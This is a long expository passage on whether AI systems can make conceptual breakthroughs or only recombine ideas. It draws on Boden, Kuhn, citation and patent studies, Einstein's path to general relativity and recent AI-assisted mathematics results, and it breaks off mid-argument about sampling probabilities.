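# Whether AI can make conceptual breakthroughs or only recombine existing ideas

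## What separates recombining ideas from a conceptual breakthrough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and philosophers of science disagree about whether AI can make conceptual breakthroughs or only recombine ideas that people have already had. The most prominent recent cases come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof with several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid.

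In March of the same year, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had explained in an interview why his colleagues prize this problem. He said they are fairly sure that a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. These possibilities roughly match the two sides of the dispute about AI. A proof now exists, but nobody can yet tell which of the two it contains, because it is 17 million lines of computer code long.

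People disagree about such results partly because they apply different standards. One is difficulty. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a reaction to the more than 350 AI-generated findings that OpenAI released in October: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." (The Fields Medal is the best-known prize for mathematicians under forty.) Another is whether people come away with an idea they can use. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, describes a new conceptual idea as one that a person can hear explained in words, grasp, and build on, such as Darwin's natural selection or Einstein's insight that gravity results from curved spacetime. By that standard the Riemann proof does not yet qualify, however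 hard the problem was, because no human has read it through, as Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

A RAND commentary from June 2025 predicted years of argument because the words "novel" and "useful" are fuzzy. Anyone can combine a few well-known facts into a correct new one. Finding an interesting one is harder, and what researchers find interesting depends on taste and fashion more than they like to admit. At the time, the commentary's author knew of no new conceptual discovery by a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The list of results has changed a great deal since then, but the words are still fuzzy. In July 2026, Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions can run in reverse. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg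 said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that this was just what he would expect AI to manage, because people struggle to check a lot of polynomials and machines do not. He did not dispute that the counterexample was correct or that it was a significant achievement for AI, only what kind of achievement it was.

Here, *recombination* means an advance that comes from joining existing ideas, methods or facts, often from different fields. A *conceptual breakthrough* is an advance that introduces a concept or framing the field lacked and changes which questions people can ask. *Deep immersion* is long work on one field's current methods and obstacles, which may lead to a new idea. One piece of work can be all three, because recombination describes where an advance came from, conceptual breakthrough describes what it did, and deep immersion describes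 how someone reached it.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. Boden cared more about the first sense, because the thinking that needs explaining is the same whether or not someone else had the idea earlier. The distinction also matters for AI, because a system that reaches an old idea without having encountered it has done something worth explaining.

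Boden then distinguished three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules. A theory of chemical molecules is one such space, and a chemist explores it by identifying another compound that the theory permits. *Creativity in a Nutshell* compares this to leaving the motorway for a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed.

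Transformational creativity changes which ideas are thinkable. For example, if every organic molecule is basically an open string of carbon atoms, then benzene cannot be a ring. The nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string be open, which allowed chemists to conceive of a whole new area of chemistry, the aromatic compounds.

Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, because even a trivial rule change permits structures that the old rules forbade. She suggests counting small tweaks as exploration, but accepts that someone must still judge whether each change is superficial or fundamental, so the taxonomy alone can't be used to settle disputes about borderline results. She also warns against dismissing the less radical kinds of creativity. Most of what professional scientists do is exploration, and even Francis Crick and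 James Watson, who found the structure of DNA, spent most of their time exploring spaces that rarer transformations had opened.

In 2009 she ranked combination as the hardest of the three for a computer, a judgement that now seems odd. She argued that a program could join stored concepts "till kingdom come", but lacked the world knowledge that lets a person see which combinations are worth keeping. LLMs, trained on a large part of what people have written, have gone a long way towards supplying that knowledge, and sceptics have shifted their doubts to other abilities. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* grants that AI models can recombine and explore but doubts that they can revise the problem itself. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, assess current methods in much the same way.

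### Kuhn's normal science and changes of paradigm

Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, drew a similar distinction in the history of whole sciences. He used "paradigm" to mean an achievement that everyone in a field recognises and that, for a time, supplies model problems and solutions. Under a paradigm, scientists do what he called normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he compared this work to solving a crossword because the solver expects the puzzle to have an answer and expects familiar methods to reach it. At first, scientists ignore or explain away results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. The field loses confidence in the paradigm only when troublesome anomalies accumulate, and a rival may then replace it. The new paradigm solves more puzzles overall but can lack an explanation for something the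 old one had explained.

Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates the difference with an example from medicine. In the middle of the nineteenth century, doctors blamed disease on noxious air. The physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London, found that they were highest on low ground, and concluded that bad vapours collected there. The correlation was real, because the low districts lay closer to the contaminated Thames, and Farr's work was competent normal science. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch, working with microscopes and culture dishes, supplied a concept missing from Farr's records, that of a microorganism that causes illness. Doctors could then ask which organism caused which disease, and how to keep it out of a wound.

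Kuhn's normal science resembles Boden's exploration, and his change of paradigm resembles her transformation, but Boden's categories apply to an individual's thinking and Kuhn's to a community. An idea that transforms its author's thinking becomes a paradigm only when other people take it up and work from it. A conceptual breakthrough can also be much smaller than a revolution in Kuhn's sense, as with Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, which left most of chemistry intact.

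### Three questions inside one contrast

Discoveries differ in source (whether the ingredients came from near or far), effect (what the result did to the field's concepts) and speed (how quickly it arrived). Historically, these have not always gone together, but the popular contrast between recombination and breakthrough treats them as one distinction. It assumes that recombination means carrying an idea from one field to another for a quick result that leaves concepts unchanged, while a breakthrough means changing a field after years of work within it.

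| Advance | Source | Effect | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (Charles Darwin, 1859) | Far: economics, together with geology | Large: one principle to explain the diversity of species | Slow: about twenty years from idea to book |
| Benzene ring (Kekulé, 1865) | Near: the chemistry of carbon compounds | Moderate: chains could close, which opened aromatic chemistry | A flash, by Kekulé's own later account, after years in the field |
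| Double helix (Crick and Watson, 1953) | Mixed: X-ray images, the chemistry of DNA's components, model-building | Moderate to large: the structure obeyed known chemistry, but heredity became a question about sequences | Fast: about eighteen months |
| Imaginary numbers (from 1545) | Near: the algebra of cubic equations | Large: negative numbers acquired square roots | Very slow: more than two centuries to general acceptance |

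Natural selection is the strongest counterexample to the popular contrast between recombining ideas and making a breakthrough. Darwin combined ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics of scarce resources, as Djajadikerta recounts, and the result was about as large a conceptual breakthrough as science has had. Darwin had no correct account of how parents pass traits to offspring, and the mechanism he later proposed was wrong, but biologists could still work with the core idea. With imaginary numbers, by contrast, mathematicians borrowed little from outside algebra and still ended up with a different notion of what a number is.

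A recent AI result illustrates the remaining combination, in which the ideas come from a distant field but the concepts stay the same. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* notes that the construction used tools from algebraic number theory, which people wouldn't usually turn to for this kind of geometry problem. The model was still answering the question Erdős had asked in 1946.

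Several of these placements are debatable. Darwin was himself a working geologist, so Lyell's contribution was less distant than the label implies. The eighteen months for the double helix cover only Crick and Watson's work, and the discovery took far longer if we include the X-ray and chemical work they drew on. Claims about sudden breakthroughs are hard to compare, and one reason is that the speed of a discovery depends on when we say it began.

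### Three meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" can describe a moment of insight, as in the story that Kekulé grasped the structure of benzene after a daydream about a snake eating its own tail. A RAND author used that story as the standard when looking for a comparable discovery by an LLM, and found none. Boden likewise allows that a style of thinking may change "in the twinkling of an eye". Sceptics tend to use the word this way, since they doubt that a machine has such moments. But this kind of suddenness is a poor test because a flash of insight is an event in someone's experience, and even in Kekulé's case the evidence is what he said afterwards.

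AI companies and the reporters who cover them more often mean a short working time. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. For the Riemann proof, Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives about six weeks, while IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) refers to months of work. These figures leave out the earlier research that the system built on. Awan makes this point about Navier–Stokes, and it also applies to Crick and Watson, who built on other people's research.

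When forecasters and people who worry about AI risk talk about a breakthrough, they usually mean a jump in results. Pagel counted solutions to famous open problems in mathematics and found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen claimed solutions in 2026, all with AI. Few people expected this. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050, and that a panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem (one of seven, each worth a million dollars) would be solved by the end of the year. Such a jump is good evidence that AI has become more capable but weak evidence that it has produced new concepts, because a system that had only become much better at searching within existing mathematics could produce the same jump.

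Historians also have reason to distrust the word "breakthrough." Kuhn observed that the more closely they look, the harder they find it to answer a question like "When was oxygen discovered?", and that a few had begun to suspect it was the wrong sort of question.

### How the AI systems work

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it on text, trillions of words by Djajadikerta's account. Given the opening of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the word that did come next, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the whole collection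 of text. The collection stops at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. Further training, often on answers that people have written or rated, teaches the model to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the training target with a score. The system makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. No human needs to have written the best answer beforehand. AlphaZero, a chess program, started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself, and reached superhuman strength within a day, with moves that startled grandmasters. Developers now apply RL to LLMs too, so "it only predicts text" is an incomplete description of current models.

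RL needs a way to score proposed answers. One way is to use a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. For a computer program this can be a suite of tests, but for a chemical hypothesis it may have to be a slow experiment. Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which every term has an exact definition and a computer can confirm that each deduction follows from what came before. Techno-Science reports that the checks on the Riemann proof covered all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement proved was the original hypothesis, and found no additional unproven assumptions. This kind of verifier can establish whether a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a new idea.

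An *agent* is a model that works through many steps, using tools and its own earlier results. Pagel compares the agents working on hard proofs to a research team. The agents draw on the published literature, propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and attempt each one. Many attempts run in parallel, and some agents supervise others and abandon approaches that aren't working. A human mathematician frames the question and guides the work.

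### A working test

Three questions are useful for assessing any result, whether a person or a machine produced it: which parts already existed, what was added, and what others could do afterwards that they could not do before. Broader arguments about whether a result is "really" new, or whether a machine can "really" be creative, tend to remain unresolved. Boden set the question of machine creativity aside as a philosophical one with no clear answer.

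By this test, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism was a conceptual breakthrough, even though most of its parts were old. Maxwell replaced separate laws, each covering a different electrical or magnetic phenomenon, with a short set of equations. These implied that waves could travel through space, including some that nobody had detected. Other people could then look for those waves and eventually build radios.

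Finding out which parts of an idea already existed takes a search of the literature rather than an impression of originality. Identifying what was added takes precision, and when AI is involved, it also means saying who added it. Alpöge, for instance, credits Claude with a particular step in his argument, which relies on a chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another). According to IBTimes UK, he wrote that Claude suggested making the length of the chain the square root of a quantity X. That is a real and specific contribution, and it is much easier to assess than the claim that an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

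The most important criterion is what others could do afterwards, because this distinguishes changing a field from solving a hard problem. Kuhn thought that a model achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for a good solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A result can do some of this without the rest. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, so they had gained at least a method. Tao went further in an October 2026 lecture, arguing that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, as The Indian Express reports in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

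The drawback is that it can take years to find out the answer, as it did with imaginary numbers, and we don't yet know it for the Riemann proof. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody knows where they are. Until someone extracts them, other mathematicians have little to build on beyond the fact that the hypothesis is true.

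## How have human breakthroughs come about?

Historians and economists give two accounts of where new ideas come from. In one, people make new ideas by combining old ones, so the most promising places to look are between bodies of knowledge that no one has yet connected. In the other, new concepts come from deep immersion in one field, because only someone who knows the field well can tell which of its many obstacles matters.

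### Combination and depth

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared producing ideas to plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each success adds to the stock available for crossing. The number of pairs among *n* ideas is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten ideas give 45 pairs and a thousand give 499,500. Weitzman argued that with so many candidates, growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

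The economist Brian Arthur made a similar argument about machines in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), calling the process "combinatorial evolution". A jet engine, for example, combines compressors, turbines and combustion systems, each of which already existed or descended from an earlier technology. But Arthur did not think combination was enough, because inventors also need natural phenomena to exploit, and scientists keep finding new ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl place Arthur and Weitzman among the optimists in a debate about economic growth, and note that the pessimists point mainly to data showing that growth at the technological frontier has been slowing.

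*The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) calls the second account the "foundational" view. This view holds that someone who has worked on a field's foundations knows its assumptions and weak points, and so notices anomalies that an outsider would miss. Kuhn's account of anomalies fits this view. The rival "tension" view holds that long immersion in a field entrenches habits of thought, and that ideas from elsewhere break them.

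If any new idea counts as a combination of something, the claim that breakthroughs come from recombination can't be wrong, but it also isn't very informative. Kaplan and Vakili accept that all innovation involves some recombination, and instead ask how far apart the combined ideas were, which researchers can measure.

### Unusual combinations and outsiders

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. It treated each pair of journals cited by a paper as a combination of two areas of knowledge. To measure how unusual each pair was, it shuffled the citations between papers at random, while preserving how many citations each paper gave and received and how these were spread over time. A pair's z-score was its actual count minus its average count in the shuffled versions, divided by the standard deviation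 of the shuffled counts. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, meaning that papers cited the two together much more often than expected by chance, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, meaning much less often.

A paper with a long reference list has many such pairs, so the study recorded two scores for each paper. The median shows how conventional the paper was overall, and the 10th percentile picks out its more unusual pairs. Most papers were very conventional. Fewer than 4% of those from the 1980s and 1990s had a median below zero. The study then counted "hits", the papers in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

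| Hit rate | Some pairs rarer than chance | Few or no such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half of papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Uzzi and colleagues found that the most successful papers combined very familiar material with a small amount of unusual material, which only 6.7% of papers did. This is evidence against the view that breadth alone or depth alone produces influential work. However, a reference list is partly a matter of presentation, and an author with a strange idea has good reason to surround it with familiar references. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him find them, and that Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds.

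Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise more directly. They built a model to predict which combinations would appear in the following year's work, and scored papers by how improbable the model found them. Their data covered 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. In the model, the expected frequency of a combination *h* is

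λ<sub>h</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> Π<sub>i∈h</sub> θ<sub>id</sub> × Π<sub>i∈h</sub> r<sub>i</sub>

where θ<sub>id</sub> is the probability that item *i* belongs to a hidden subject area *d*, and r<sub>i</sub> reflects how prominent the item already is. Combinations of popular items from the same area get a high value, and a low value means surprise. Shi and Evans ran the model once on a paper's keywords, which they call its content, and once on the journals it cited, which they call its context.

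Shi and Evans found that biomedical papers with the most surprising content were about twice as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations. Papers with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely, and papers that were surprising in both ways were about five times as likely. Unusual careers and unusual teams somewhat predicted such papers, but the best predictor was what Shi and Evans call an expedition, in which scientists from one field publish a solution to a problem for readers in a distant one. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be in the top 10%.

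Shi and Evans connect this with *abduction*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring a new hypothesis that would explain what people have observed. Abduction seems to place contradictory requirements on a scientist, who must know a field well enough to find an anomaly surprising, but know enough outside it to imagine why the anomaly should not be surprising. They answer that these abilities usually belong to different people, and that someone from outside the field brings the approach to a problem insiders have framed.

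I would expect the data to flatter the visitors, though, because they contain only papers that passed peer review.

Most outsiders who misunderstood the problem left no record. In patents, where nobody enforces boundaries between fields, expeditions across them had no significant association with hits.

### Opening a topic or attracting citations

Both studies define success by citations. Kaplan and Vakili wanted to separate new ideas from valuable ones, so they used the wording of patents as a second measure. They studied a narrow area of chemistry that covers fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules first identified in 1985) and the related carbon nanotubes. They collected the 2,826 US patents in this area granted up to 2008 and merged those with identical abstracts, which left 2,384 inventions.

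They then ran a topic model on the abstracts. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates what share of each document belongs to each group. They set the model to find 100 topics, which three nanotechnology specialists labelled. A patent counted as opening a topic if the topic's share of its abstract was above 0.2 and the application was filed within twelve months of the topic's first appearance. There were 189 such patents.

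Kaplan and Vakili used the earlier patents each inventor cited to measure how widely the inventor had searched. They calculated how far apart the cited patents were in the patent office's classification and how diverse they were. Diversity is 1 − Σs<sub>j</sub>² before a correction for small numbers, where s<sub>j</sub> is the share of citations going to class *j*. A patent that cites a single class scores 0, and one that divides its citations equally among four classes scores 0.75.

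Patents that drew on distant or diverse classes were less likely to open a topic. They tended to receive more citations over the next five years, but this result was statistically significant only for distance. With other factors held at their averages, patents that opened a topic had a 7.2% chance of reaching the top 5% by citations, against 2.4% for the rest. Still, only 20 of the 189 topic-opening patents were among the most cited.

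This is the best quantitative evidence here for deep immersion, because the study measured novelty separately from popularity. But it covers only one field, and a new cluster of words is only a rough sign of a new concept. For example, one of the 100 topics was reinforced golf balls, and the first patent for putting nanotubes in one may have opened that topic without changing how anyone thinks about carbon.

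### Why citations are a weak sign of conceptual change

Papers that describe methods are often heavily cited because scientists cite what they use. One of the fifteen most cited papers describes a program for searching protein and DNA databases. Shi and Evans put it in the 97th percentile for surprising context but only the 15th for surprising content, since it was a widely useful tool rather than a surprising biological finding. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) report in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction* that a 1976 paper on a quick way to measure protein concentration has been among the most cited in biology every year since 1982. But a concept that everyone has absorbed may stop attracting citations, as with natural selection, which biologists seldom cite Darwin for when they rely on it.

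Citation habits also vary by field. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes an earlier study of Dutch physics in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than core ones by raw citation counts, but the gap narrowed with relative measures. Interpretations of patent citations differ too. Kaplan and Vakili treat them as a sign of economic value, whereas IESE Business School's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026) describes them as a measure of technological impact and uses stock-market reactions to measure economic value.

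A deeper problem with measuring combinations of existing journals or keywords is that a concept with no keyword yet can't be counted this way. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* distinguishes novelty, an unusual combination of existing topics, from originality, the first appearance of a concept, theory or method. Shi and Evans found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had surprising content but less surprising contexts than average, and concluded that prize committees undervalue work that crosses fields. Their findings would also make sense if the most important discoveries tended to come from inside a field.

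Li and colleagues tried to measure whether papers displace the work they build on. Their index compares three groups of later papers: those that cite a paper but none of its references (*a*), those that cite both (*b*), and those that cite only the references (*c*). The index is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), and a positive value suggests displacement. In 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, the share with a positive value fell from 50% to 20%, while the share with unusual journal pairs rose from 35% to 55%. Displacement and unusual pairings were negatively correlated in every discipline and period, and for every team size. This supports treating recombination and displacement as distinct, but the decline in positive values is harder to interpret, because longer reference lists give later authors more old work to cite, which lowers the index.

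*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) proposes another measure, "prescience", which is how much less surprising a paper's combination has become two years after publication. This comes closer to measuring whether other people took up the idea. But two years is a short time for a conceptual change, and a paper can score well by being early to a trend it did nothing to start.

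### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that nobody is born with deep knowledge of a field, so as the field grows, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest.

In Jones's model, the cost of an education is (*bD*)<sup>ε</sup>, where *D* is the depth of knowledge in an area, *b* is the breadth of it that a person learns, and ε is a positive number. When *D* rises, a person has to reduce *b* to keep the cost constant. But people with less breadth are less productive in the model.

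Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999, using a public website to find birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. Age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and lone inventors became roughly 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Patents that built on a larger tree of earlier patents had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Yet inventors in almost every field produced their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that people choose careers partly by comparing the cost of training with the likely income, so they won't study much longer for one field than for another, and those in deeper fields specialise more narrowly instead. The inventors with known ages were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also held within that group.

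This burden is different for a large language model. Its developers train it once, and every copy starts with the same knowledge, whereas each human specialist has to start from scratch. It can also learn geometry without giving up immunology. If human scientists miss connections because no one person can reach the frontier of two fields, a model trained on both has an advantage.

People working in a field learn things they wouldn't learn by reading about it. Kaplan and Vakili cite ethnographic research on nanotechnology, which found that much knowledge passed between groups through exchanges of students and materials, comments on each other's work, and problem-solving workshops. A lot of this knowledge never appears in a journal. Neither do most failed attempts, though insiders often learn from them which obstacle matters. An AI system can make its own attempts and find out which ones fail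 if it has a verifier to test them, but it has to do this in addition to reading.

A model also won't necessarily use its access to every field. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues argue in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) that language models asked for new research ideas tend to recombine fashionable ones. They built a separate system to pick plausible combinations that no existing group of authors seemed to be in a position to propose. Its ideas were more varied than those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and of similar or better quality. So the tendency appears to lie partly in how the models choose ideas, which developers can change.

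Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They suggest that a large memory helps with recombining ideas, but that selective forgetting helps with replacing a theory, because a compressed memory leads to simpler theories. If so, AI would mostly speed up recombination. This is a hypothesis, based largely on differences between small and large teams. It's unclear whether it implies that neural networks would be worse at replacing theories, since they also have to compress what they read.

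### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Albert Einstein's theory of gravity is a useful case because its history, including its failures, is unusually well documented. In 1907 Einstein was a patent examiner in Bern, writing a review of special relativity, which he had published two years earlier. In special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. A natural response was to adjust Newton's formula to obey this speed limit, and several physicists tried to do so.

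Physicists had known for centuries that all bodies fall at the same rate, and Einstein concentrated on this fact. In Newton's theory, a body has an inertial mass *m*<sub>i</sub>, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass *m*<sub>g</sub>, which gravity pulls on. A falling body obeys *m*<sub>i</sub>*a* = *m*<sub>g</sub>*g*, so all bodies fall at the same rate only if the ratio of the two masses is the same for every body. Experiments had confirmed that it is, but Newton's theory did not explain why. Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would not feel their own weight, and that nobody in a small closed room could tell gravity from acceleration. He made this equivalence a principle, which implied that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

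This step depended on seeing that a familiar coincidence needed explaining, as the foundational view would predict, and it required no material from outside physics.

By 1912 the equivalence principle had led Einstein to conclude that gravity should alter ordinary geometry. Under special relativity, rulers laid along the rim of a spinning disc shorten but those laid along the radius don't, so the circumference divided by the diameter no longer equals π. If acceleration can have this effect, gravity should too. Einstein knew little of the mathematics he needed to develop this idea. He moved to Zurich that summer and asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who was now a professor of geometry. Grossmann directed him to Bernhard Riemann's work on curved spaces and to the calculus that later mathematicians, notably Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita, had developed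 for it.

The central object in this geometry is the metric, which gives the distance between neighbouring points:

ds² = Σ g<sub>μν</sub> dx<sup>μ</sup> dx<sup>ν</sup>

Einstein used existing mathematics in general relativity, but his idea that gravity is the geometry of four-dimensional spacetime was new. The metric that describes this geometry has ten independent components. Einstein let them vary from place to place, and they replaced the single gravitational potential of Newton's theory.

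Einstein still needed equations for how matter determines the metric. His notebook from the winter of 1912–13 shows that he considered expressions very close to the right ones and rejected them, partly because he thought they would not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different set, which kept their form only in a restricted class of coordinate systems. Einstein then argued, wrongly, that no fully general theory was possible, and he defended the 1913 theory for about two years.

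Mercury's orbit gave Einstein a reason to doubt his new theory. The long axis of the orbit slowly turns, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Some had proposed an unseen planet near the Sun as the cause. Einstein had hoped to explain the discrepancy since 1907, and in 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that the new theory accounted for only 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein did not publish the result or give up the theory.

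In autumn 1915 he found that the equations also failed for rotating frames of reference, one of the cases he had most wanted them to cover. He went back to the mathematics he had put aside and presented four papers in Berlin that November. In the third he recalculated Mercury's orbit, for which the theory gives an extra turn per revolution of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the long axis of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which makes 43 arcseconds, and the formula has no free parameter to adjust. Einstein could do the calculation quickly because he and Besso had already worked out the method for the failed theory. The final equations followed a week later.

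General relativity needed both deep work in physics and mathematics borrowed from outside it. Grossmann and his colleagues had known the geometry for years but had no reason to connect it with falling bodies, while Einstein had the physical principle for five years before he had the mathematics to express it. Once he had put the problem in geometrical form, someone else could make rapid progress on it. The mathematician David Hilbert heard him lecture in the summer of 1915 and had his own version of the equations by November. Formulating the problem therefore seems to have been the scarcer contribution, and it is the part to watch in tests of whether a language model can rediscover relativity from older texts. A count of unusual journal pairs might have registered Grossmann's geometry in 1913, but it would probably have missed Einstein's 1907 idea, which relied on facts that every physicist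 already knew.

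## Can a system trained on existing texts go beyond them?

The training text of a large language model contains the facts behind Einstein's 1907 idea about gravity, but many critics hold that such a model could never take a step like his. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting text that already exists.
2. Its outputs are therefore always combinations of what was in that text.
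3. Conceptual breakthroughs lie outside those combinations.
4. So a language model can't make a conceptual breakthrough.

The argument that AI cannot make breakthroughs because it only combines existing ideas needs a single meaning of "combination" that covers everything a model writes but excludes breakthroughs. If the word means any arrangement of known words and symbols, it covers everything a model writes, but it also covers Einstein's papers, so it does not rule out breakthroughs. If it means only arrangements that a well-read person would find unsurprising, it excludes breakthroughs, but it is not obvious that it covers everything a model writes.

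### What training rewards

The claim about training is accurate for the first stage, which reduces a network's error at predicting the next word. But this stage doesn't specify how the network should make its predictions. Suppose a text gives the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A network that has only stored earlier texts will probably get the product wrong, while one that has learned a procedure for multiplication will get it right, so training favours the procedure. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has learned it.

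Reinforcement learning (RL) does not tie a system to existing examples at all, because it rewards whatever scores well. The standard example is a move in the board game Go, played by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 looked like a mistake to many commentators. DeepMind put the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then also from games against itself, and it rated the move highly even though the human games made it improbable.

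In *The Einstein AI model*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf (2025) calls move 37 a straight-A student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already posed. He says something on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he added that the scientific equivalent of inventing the game is asking a truly original question.

Wolf's wider argument draws on his own career. He excelled at school because he could predict what his teachers and examiners wanted, but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned or invent anything that wasn't in a book. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student by training models to be helpful and agreeable and measuring progress with hard exam questions that have known answers. He contrasts this with Copernicus, who had to go against nearly everything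 in what Wolf calls his training dataset.

van der Schaar Lab's *From Phenomena to Problems* makes a similar point about machine learning in general. Supervised learning assumes that someone has supplied the right answers, RL assumes a reward and an environment, and even agents usually inherit a fixed definition of their task. On this view the trouble lies in what developers optimise models for, and adding more text would not remove it.

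This suggests revising the opening premise to say that training rewards success at problems someone has already framed. Move 37 is consistent with this version. But the revised premise supports a weaker conclusion, because a system can acquire abilities in training that people later use for something else. For example, a researcher can ask a model which assumption in a field is most likely to be wrong, even if no one rewarded it for answering that question. Wolf and the van der Schaar Lab both treat the limitation as a result of how developers build models now, and one that different training might fix.

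### Low probability is not impossibility

The claim that outputs stay within combinations of the training text is false if it means that a model can't produce anything else. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function, the softmax, that never returns exactly zero. It therefore gives some probability to every possible string of words, including a correct theory that nobody has thought of. (Many systems discard the least likely words at each step, which does put some strings out of reach.)

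However, this is a very weak form of ability. If an idea has probability *p* of appearing on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts | Chance of appearing in 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
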